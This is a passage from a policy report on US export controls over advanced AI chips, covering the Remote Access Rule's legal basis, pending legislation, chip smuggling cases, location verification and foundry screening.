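There are reasons to worry less about domestic rentals. The US government can demand records from a provider in Virginia and order it to stop the rental without another government's help. A Chinese military contractor might also be reluctant to put sensitive work on computers that American investigators can reach. The catch-all controls that BIS described in May 2025 can still apply when Americans knowingly support certain weapons or military intelligence uses.

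These points reduce the risk for openly military work but help less with a commercial company that trains a general model and later shares it with the armed forces. The AI Diffusion Rule's red flag for American cloud providers addressed part of this problem, but BIS removed the basis for that red flag by deleting the control on model weights. A Chinese company can now probably rent more computing power without a license in the United States than in Norway.

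Congress has considered covering domestic data centers. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill, which has not become law, would let BIS regulate foreign customers' remote access to any item under the EAR, which includes everything inside the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the bill as aimed at foreign access to computers hosted in the United States and likely to require more checks on customers.

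### Separate providers, private information and the cost of checking

A restricted company can still spread its rentals over several providers whose sites are not linked. Each provider may comply fully without knowing about the others. Providers have no general duty to tell BIS about restricted customers below the threshold, so BIS may not see the total. It would see the total if each provider periodically reported its largest restricted customers. The extra work would be modest because providers already have to identify those customers.

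Privacy is a problem mainly because BIS treats an inability to answer the same as a refusal. A European data center may have promised its customers confidentiality, and the people who own those customers may have rights under data protection law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about individuals and does not usually protect a company's name, so confidentiality clauses are likely to cause more trouble. Operators can amend these clauses, but customers that compete with one another may object to a server manufacturer learning how much computing power each rents. An independent auditor could examine the customer list and give the supplier only its conclusion, if BIS accepted that as sufficient.

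How much work it takes to check ownership depends heavily on how BIS counts customers. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 H100s, no linked sites and no customer that rents more than 500. If BIS applies the threshold to each customer separately, the company can be fairly sure that it is below the limit once it has ruled out common ownership among its largest customers. If BIS adds customers together, the company has to check them until the unchecked ones rent fewer than 758 chips in total. It could leave 300 customers with two chips each unchecked, but it would have to check almost all the others.

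Under either calculation, BIS still expects data centers to screen their customers and suppliers to collect evidence of that screening. Large cloud companies already screen customers for sanctions and can add questions about ownership. A small provider might have to pay for access to company registers, translate documents and trace owners through holding companies in several countries, then repeat the work whenever ownership changes. Some will find it cheaper to turn away customers with any Chinese investor, including many that section 744.24 does not restrict. BIS could reduce this burden by setting a minimum ownership percentage, or by stating that customers renting fewer than a certain number of chips need only confirm where their ultimate parent is headquartered.

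## Whether the Commerce Department may regulate cloud access

Section 744.24 depends on BIS having the authority to control what a foreign data center does with chips it already owns. The agency's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports, transfers within a foreign country and certain activities of Americans. The act does not mention renting out computing power, and BIS had long told cloud companies that the EAR did not cover it.

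### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the regulations apply to them. In 2009 it said that the EAR did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by WilmerHale). If a customer used the rented machines to produce a controlled design and then sent it abroad, the customer was the exporter.

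According to Latham & Watkins, BIS extended this reasoning in 2011, when it concluded that a cloud provider did not need export licenses for foreign employees who maintained servers holding customers' controlled data, since the provider was not exporting the data. In 2014 BIS decided that a customer who runs a program in the cloud without downloading it has not received an export. Online software companies could then grow without treating each new foreign customer's use of their software as a possible export.

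The opinions leave BIS some room to regulate cloud access, because each addressed particular facts and none dealt with a data center that buys listed chips to rent them to a company that could not buy them itself. But Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had based their compliance systems on the understanding in these opinions for nearly twenty years.

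Under the 2009 reasoning, a Chinese customer who trains a model in Norway and downloads the weights is the exporter. BIS could have regulated that download through a control on weights. The only such control it wrote covered just the largest closed models, and the Remote Access Rule deleted it.

### Regulating the chips instead of the service

The Remote Access Rule places its conditions on hardware, which is clearly an item under the EAR. How well this works depends on when the rental begins.

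Suppose a Norwegian data center already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company and orders 1,000 more from an American supplier. Because the supplier is exporting chips, BIS may ask what they will be used for, as it has done with supercomputers since 2022. In January 2026, BIS also attached conditions about remote users to licenses for H200 sales to China. A court would have little reason to treat a similar condition on the Norwegian sale as regulation of cloud services, even though it would concern the buyer's cloud customers.

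If the data center instead starts renting out chips it already owns, nothing crosses a border. BIS then has to treat the new end use as an in-country transfer, a term the 2018 act defines as the EAR does. The act also covers transfers by foreigners, so it does not matter that the operator is Norwegian.

BIS enforces its rules on in-country transfers. In January 2026 it imposed a $1.5 million penalty on the German company Exyte, whose Chinese affiliate had arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 uncontrolled items, such as flowmeters, to a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* concludes from the case that a change of use can require a license even if the item never moves, but the case does not test this because the flowmeters did move.

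A data center operator that signs a contract with a Chinese cloud customer could argue that neither the end user nor the end use of its chips has changed. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a cloud customer never receives the chips. The operator was also already renting out computing power before the contract.

BIS has a stronger argument that cloud access changes a chip's end use than that it changes the end user. If a Turkish workshop buys an American lathe to make car parts and later uses it to make missile parts for Iran, the end use has clearly changed, even though the owner and the lathe stay where they are and the Iranian customer never touches the machine. A data center that starts training models for a Chinese company has arguably changed the end use of its chips in the same way.

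The comparison is weaker for harmless work. Missile parts are dangerous whoever orders them, but section 744.24 also covers a Chinese bank's customer service chatbot, which would need no license if the bank were German. Here BIS is restricting a service because of who buys it, which is closest to what it said in 2009 it did not regulate. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The 90-day license requirement for existing rentals is the hardest part to defend, because the rentals have not changed.

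### The 2023 phrase "for an entity"

BIS also claims that part of the control already existed in the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. That test covers chips shipped "for an entity" that is a restricted company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS wrote in its introduction to the Remote Access Rule that this requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments that the restricted company receives, and that it also covers shipments on the company's behalf. BIS gave two examples. In one, the restricted company buys the chips, directly or indirectly. In the other, it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data center, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

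The wording gives BIS a reasonable starting point, because "for" should mean more than "to". If a Shenzhen company pays for servers and has them delivered to a hosting company in Rotterdam, the servers are for the Shenzhen company in any ordinary sense. The same is true of a data center built for a single Chinese tenant.

The phrase gives less support to the 50 percent test. If a Malaysian data center rents 510 of its 1,000 GPUs to a Chinese company, the other 490 are for somebody else. BIS also measures the customer's share of the whole data center, not of the shipment, so a supplier delivering another server for a Malaysian hospital could be shipping "for" the Chinese company. The 2023 regulation contained no percentage, so a supplier in 2024 could not have known that it needed a license if the Chinese company rented 510 GPUs but not if it rented 490.

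BIS had a chance to explain its reading six months before the new rule, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the agency was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. This had been in doubt because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the stronger chips into a different part of the EAR, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. For a year, that requirement was in a provision that BIS had announced it would not enforce. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes confusion across the industry and a risk of inadvertent violations.

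The May guidance opens by describing exports "to entities headquartered" in D:5 countries or Macau. It states that genuine data center operators need not stop using their chips because of the guidance, provided they otherwise comply with the EAR. It does not mention remote users or a 50 percent test. BIS can point out that it was answering a narrower question and that its assurance lasted only "until further notice", but an operator with a large Chinese tenant would still have had good reason to feel reassured.

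### Whether to disclose past rentals

Companies that follow BIS's advice and report their own violations of the 2023 requirement do so in the hope of a lower penalty. Three settlements from 2026 give an idea of what this is worth:

| Company | Value of the goods | Penalty | Self-disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million, partly suspended | Yes |
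| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | None mentioned by BIS |

Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, the legal maximum, while the two companies that reported themselves paid about half the value of theirs. The cases also differed in other ways, so self-reporting may not explain the whole gap. At these rates, a supplier that sold $30 million of servers to a data center with a dominant Chinese tenant would risk a $60 million penalty, or about $15 million if it reported itself.

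But a supplier that discloses also accepts BIS's reading of "for an entity", which it might have challenged successfully. Waiting is also risky, because the government generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case, so shipments from late 2023 remain open to action until late 2028.

Some case law supports the objection in National Law Review that BIS's reading is retroactive. Agencies may usually explain an existing rule without issuing a new regulation, but American courts often refuse to let an agency punish a company that had no fair notice of what a regulation required. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of old regulations, partly because that reading would have created large liabilities for conduct the department had long tolerated.

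Under those principles, a supplier that knowingly equipped a data center for one Chinese tenant has a weak defense, because it had some warning from the phrase "for an entity". A supplier that sold to a site where a Chinese customer had 55 percent has a much better defense.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Since 2024, Congress has considered legislation to settle whether the department has this authority. The House passed an early version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if not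 enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add remote access by foreigners to the activities that the government may control under the 2018 act. The bill defines remote access as using an item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would also extend the 2018 act's licensing and penalty provisions to people who provide such access. BIS would still have to write regulations before the bill restricted any rental.

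*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shows that the House and Senate versions of the bill differ considerably.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
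| Services | Any access over a network, apparently including finished software | Rented computing infrastructure only |

IAPS considers the Senate version too narrow because it would cover a customer who rents bare machines and installs its own training software, but not one who trains the same model on a platform the provider manages. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms while still covering only items on the control list.

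The House version could also give BIS clear power over access to AI models. The issue became practical in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. IAPS notes that the department's letter did not make clear whether using a model online, without obtaining its weights, counted as an export. Under the 2014 opinion, using software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests that it read the letter as covering online use.

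### What the bill implies about existing law

Supporters of the bill, which BIS itself had backed, described current law in ways that weaken BIS's case for regulating cloud access. Lawler told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". McCormick said that BIS had no authority to require a license when bad actors train models on chips under US jurisdiction. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data center, the case that section 744.24 covers.

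This is limited evidence of what the 2018 act means. Courts give little weight to what later members of Congress thought an act meant, especially when the later bill has not become law. The bill's supporters also did not all make the same claim. Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, so the law could still cover some of it indirectly.

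The bill would also go much further than the rule by letting BIS license access itself, whether or not anyone had exported a chip or changed its use. The House version would even cover data centers inside the United States. BIS could have wanted those powers while believing that it could already attach conditions to chips sent abroad. This is a sound defense of the rule for new shipments, but it is less persuasive for chips already installed, where the license requirement comes close to the power the bill would create.

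### Remote access in the defense bill

Congress may also regulate remote access through the annual defense bill, which it has passed every year for half a century. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that it contains language, backed by McCormick, meant to prevent Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers.

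By 4 December Congress had not released the final text, and accounts of it differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

If the package becomes law, BIS should have a much firmer basis for restricting rentals of the chips the package covers. Its authority over rentals of older chips, such as the H100, might still depend on the 2018 act. The new law would probably not settle disputes about rentals between 2023 and 2026, and companies might cite it as evidence that BIS previously lacked the power.

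### The earlier plan to identify cloud customers

The government had previously tried to regulate cloud providers without calling their service an export. In January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the department to also require reports on foreign customers who train powerful models.

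In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to run customer identification programs and drop any foreign reseller that did not, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The American providers would also have had to certify their programs to BIS every year and report foreign customers training large models usable for cyberattacks. BIS could have ordered providers to limit or cut off service to foreign hackers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* compares the plan to customer checks in other industries meant to catch fraud and terrorist financing.

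BIS had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the 2023 order and with it the instruction to collect reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, but the Remote Access Rule instead gives chip suppliers the main duty to ask questions.

The executive orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A rental is a transaction even if nothing is exported, so this law avoids the problem of the 2009 opinion and can cover data centers inside the United States. The 2024 proposal would not have covered foreign cloud companies that did not resell an American service, including many of the Malaysian companies that now worry BIS. Rules under the emergency law are also easier to challenge. In 2020 federal judges blocked Commerce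 Department restrictions on TikTok that relied on it.

### How a court challenge might run

A company challenging a federal regulation usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside rules that are arbitrary, exceed an agency's authority or skip required steps. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of that act, including its provisions on judicial review. A data center operator therefore cannot ask a judge to overturn section 744.24 because 12 million TPP is a poorly chosen number or because BIS took comments only after issuing the rule.

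A challenger can still argue that BIS has acted entirely outside its powers, but such claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to a Hail Mary pass in American football. The federal appeals court in Washington considered one in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), brought by a textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its authority and violated a clear and specific prohibition in the statute, and it failed.

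An operator would struggle to meet that standard. The 2018 act does not forbid BIS from treating a rental as a change of end use, so the rule could survive even if a judge thought another reading was better. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to agencies. But that decision interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, and it is uncertain how much it would help an operator in a case where that law's review provisions do not apply.

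The operator could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against the agency partly because Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs. The operator could point to Congress's failure to pass the Remote Access Security Act, although that bill has stalled and has not been voted down. The government would reply that a rule expected to produce about a hundred license applications a year is not of vast importance, and that courts should be slow to apply the doctrine to national security, though the law on this is unsettled.

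A company has better arguments if it waits for BIS to accuse it of a violation. BIS must offer a hearing before imposing a civil penalty, and the company could argue there that it had no fair notice of the 50 percent test. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove that the company broke the law willfully. That would be difficult for a rental in 2024, when BIS's published advice was that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR.

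Few companies are likely to risk suing BIS. It decides the license applications of the suppliers and data centers that would sue, and it can put a foreign operator on the Entity List, which could cut off the operator's supply of American chips long before a court ruled. Exyte, Bosch and Applied Materials all settled.

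## Detecting smuggled chips and disguised chip orders

Even if section 744.24 survives legal challenges, BIS can enforce it only if the agency knows where chips are and who ordered them. A restricted company can have intermediaries smuggle finished chips into China, or it can design its own chip and have a front company order it from a foreign factory.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Later estimates build on one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organization in Washington. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

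CNAS estimated annual sales of banned chips in China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Newspaper reporters had found 70 to 100 dealers. CNAS used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Middle values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips give 120,000 chips a year. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the trade knows how much a typical dealer sells.

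*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated the total through the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It averaged two methods. One updated the CNAS count of dealers and gave about 700,000. The other added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000.

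The adjustment for undetected smuggling is the weakest step in Epoch AI's estimate. It assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged total, and prosecutors had proved neither in court when Epoch AI published. A ChinaTalk estimate of 452,000 falls within the same range, but it started from the CNAS figure, so it is not independent confirmation.

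Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about 4.6 billion TPP, more than 380 times what a data center may provide to restricted companies without a license. These estimates exclude rented chips.

### The criminal cases

The Commerce and Justice departments say the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In the largest, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion of servers and that the men diverted at least $510 million of them to China, as TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports. Super Micro said the alleged conduct violated its policies. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

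In October 2026 prosecutors charged the owner of a California computer company with smuggling $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore, using papers that misstated their destination. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* points out that sales to those two countries needed no license. Most such sales have required one since 19 November, so BIS would now see a comparable order before it shipped, although a forged application could still mislead the agency.

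In some smaller cases, buyers used little disguise. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes charges against four people in November 2025 over hundreds of GPUs. Their alleged front company was called Janford Realtor, and a real estate business ordering data center processors would have been a red flag for a supplier to resolve.

Such questions do not help if the seller's own staff are involved. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, with illegally selling 130 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). With eight B300 chips each, those servers would total about 56 million TPP.

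### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that American officials inspected in June 2025, is under criminal investigation. Business Today reports that the Commerce Department began looking into it in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The departments have announced no charges against the company or its chief executive.

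The main public evidence of possible diversion by Megaspeed is a gap between two counts. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had found servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not count. Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. Megaspeed has said it complies with the law, including US export controls, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of diversion.

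### Shipping records and inspections

BIS can now make the same comparison across the five designated countries. For each lawful delivery there, it should have either a license or one of the monthly reports that section 743.10 of the EAR requires for American recipients. Its older source, the electronic filings that exporters make when goods leave the United States, does not cover servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

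Suppose the reports show that an American company received 5,000 GPUs in Johor. Malaysia requires a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export such chips. If it has issued none, all 5,000 should still be in Malaysia. If an inspector finds only 3,000, someone has probably broken Malaysian law as well as American law, so the local police can investigate. This check depends on the two governments exchanging records. Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose their GPU imports would give BIS another figure to compare.

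The reports do not show what happened to chips delivered before November, and they depend on truthful paperwork. Nvidia sells through server makers, distributors and a large network of small resellers, and each resale is another chance to forge a document. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes certifying distributors and requiring the use of approved shipping companies that would report to BIS.

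Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants put dummy servers in place of equipment already sent to China and relabeled them with serial numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited an earlier report that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other servers when they heard an inspection was coming.

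An inspector who switches on a server and has its chips prove their identity electronically is much harder to fool than one who reads stickers. The inspector does not need to test every machine. If a tenth of the servers at a site are dummies, a random sample of 30 will include at least one about 96 percent of the time. If only one in a hundred is a dummy, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including one.

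Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that BIS pick chips by serial number and have their owners ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Sending in a few chips would be a small burden because data centers already replace failed GPUs, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 chips. The scheme needs a registry of who owns each chip, which BIS does not have.

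### What a chip's response time reveals

Advanced Nvidia chips contain a secret key with which they can prove their identity over a network. In delay-based location verification, a trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends a chip a challenge, and the chip uses its key to answer. The server times the exchange and halves it to get the one-way time. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers in T milliseconds one way can be at most this far from the server:

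D = 200 × T kilometers

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives an example using a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo responds in 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 kilometers of Osaka. The nearest part of China is about 1,000 kilometers away, so the chip cannot be there. A chip in Shanghai responds in 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 kilometers away. That limit is well above the true distance of about 1,370 kilometers because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. The slow response gives investigators a reason to look because it cannot rule out China, but it does not prove that the chip is there.

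The method suits Malaysia and Singapore better than Japan because they are farther from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so any chip that responds to a Singapore landmark within 9.8 milliseconds is outside China. A chip in Johor, just across the strait, should respond much faster than that. For a landmark in Bangkok, the limit would be about 4 milliseconds, because China's Yunnan province is only about 820 kilometers away.

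IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the technique and the number of landmarks. That is too coarse to locate a building but often enough to tell which country a chip is in. A smuggler gains nothing by delaying a chip's responses, because the delay only makes the chip appear farther from the landmark.

Speeding up the signals would help a smuggler more. A private fiber line avoids detours, but a signal from Shanghai would still take about 6.8 milliseconds to reach Osaka, too slow for the chip to pass as being outside China. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, which could cut the trip to 4.6 milliseconds and let the chip pass. A regulator could base the formula on that higher speed, but then a legitimate chip in Tokyo would have a limit of 1,400 kilometers, which includes Shanghai.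 IAPS thinks more than half of legitimate chips might fail a test that strict.

Stealing a chip's key is probably a more practical way to cheat. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A device in Malaysia could then respond to location checks in place of a chip running in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each GPU by its hardware characteristics, which worked in up to 100 percent of cases in small tests.

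A chip that is in a warehouse or cut off from the internet does not respond to a location check, and the missing response is informative only if somebody knows that the chip should be running and where. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location. It concludes that the method would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. One shortcoming that matters especially for the Remote Access Rule is that a GPU in Johor will pass every location check even if a Chinese company is renting it.

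The cost of verifying chip locations is modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The higher figure is for 500 servers at $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Like the AI OVERWATCH Act, it is due to go into the annual defense bill, and Eastland reports that it changed little during the negotiations. It was not yet law on 5 December.

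The committee's version would give the commerce secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the secretary could choose from several mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits, so the act would not guarantee that any chip must respond to a landmark server. The audits could also be announced in advance, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Since the requirement applies to chips when they are exported or change hands, it would not automatically cover those already installed abroad.

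The bill would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. These reports may be as useful as the location checks, because manufacturers hear from distributors, repair staff and rival customers long before BIS does.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection looks weak, because Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment but has confirmed that it is developing its own location software, which customers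 could choose to use.

Customers' trust is a more serious concern. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied building in any such controls. Buyers elsewhere might also turn to Huawei to avoid American monitoring. Supporters answer that a landmark receives only a chip's identity and rough distance, and nothing about the data it processes. The bill also states that it does not require a "kill switch", according to *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer from the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. This may not reassure a government that distrusts Washington, since a later software update could let the same secure channel carry other commands.

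### Chips ordered under another name

Instead of smuggling Nvidia chips, a restricted company can have a foreign foundry, such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), manufacture the company's own chip designs. A front company can place the order, misdescribe the chip and pass the finished chips to the restricted company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC this way.

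In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for the company turned out to match one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and related companies to the Entity List, 16 organizations in all, including two in Singapore. But when BIS lists a shell company, its owners can register a new one within days.

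Foundries have trouble recognizing disguised chip orders. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told them to be suspicious of designs with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS (2025) later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order chips with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packaging company join two of them into one processor. Some contracts also stopped foundries from examining the design files, which do not always reveal a chip's performance.

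BIS therefore reversed the burden in January 2025. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made with a process of about 16 nanometers or newer is a controlled data center chip, whatever the customer says. It could overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

- BIS has vetted the designer and put it on a public list of approved designers.
- The designer qualifies as authorized. Its headquarters must be in Taiwan or a country in groups A:1 or A:5, it must have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and it must give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS.
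- The foundry, or a packaging company that BIS has approved, packages the chip and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer could hold it only if it had also applied for approval, and the status ended 180 days after the application. A company that applied on 14 April would have lost the status on 11 October if BIS had not approved it by then.

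The Remote Access Rule bars designers linked to D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five designated countries from using the attestation route. It also requires a license to send a presumed data center chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to National Law Review. BIS needed this provision because the presumption had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which the new rule deleted.

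The change is hard on Israel, which has a large chip design industry and is in group D:4. Suppose an Israeli start-up designs a 10-billion-transistor chip for cars. Last year its foundry could have packaged the chip, attested to the transistor count and shipped it. It can no longer do this, and Israel's membership of A:6 does not let the start-up become authorized. Unless the start-up gets individual approval, its foundry needs a license to ship the chip, even though the chip is far too weak to train an AI model.

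American companies with design centers in Israel may also have to check whether they qualify, because the rule applies to the designer's location as well as its parent's. The risk to the foundry is lower if it can treat an approved American parent as the designer. BIS could remove most of the problem by naming Israel alongside Taiwan, which also had to be named to qualify. Israeli designers would then have to report through their foundries, so BIS would still learn who was ordering what.

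### What BIS can inspect

All these controls produce information that somebody has to check. In 2025 BIS had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. Those officers also check machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else under the EAR, and they need the host government's cooperation to visit a site.

BIS publishes no count of the foreign data centers that hold advanced AI chips. If there were 300 in the five designated countries, an officer who inspected two a week and did nothing else would take about three years to visit each of them once. Epoch AI notes that smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly moved the $510 million of servers described in the indictment in two months, April and May 2025.

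The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice its 2024 budget of $191 million. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not be enough, partly because the agency's technology is outdated. They favor accredited private auditors, who could visit far more sites than BIS can, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. BIS would also have to stop data centers from choosing the most lenient auditor, for example by assigning auditors itself and charging the data centers for the visits.

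Informants could help at little cost. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House. An informant could receive between $25 million and $76 million from a penalty the size of Applied Materials' $252 million, which is a strong incentive for a warehouse manager who knows which servers are dummies. BIS would still need investigators to follow up, and the bill would require it to open a formal investigation of every credible report within 60 days.

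## Effects on Chinese developers, host countries and US suppliers

By 5 December 2026, 16 days after the Remote Access Rule took effect, companies had cancelled contracts and halted shipments, and rental prices for some chips had fallen. So far there are only forecasts of how much the rule will slow Chinese AI or Southeast Asian growth, and nearly all of them depend on how many licenses BIS grants before the 17 February 2027 deadline for existing providers.

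### How much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad

According to The Independent Singapore's *China’s AI champions shift training to Southeast Asia* (2025), the Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance had by late 2025 moved key stages of training for their newest language models to data centers in Singapore and Malaysia, whose foreign owners had bought Nvidia chips lawfully. DeepSeek trained in China on chips it had stockpiled.

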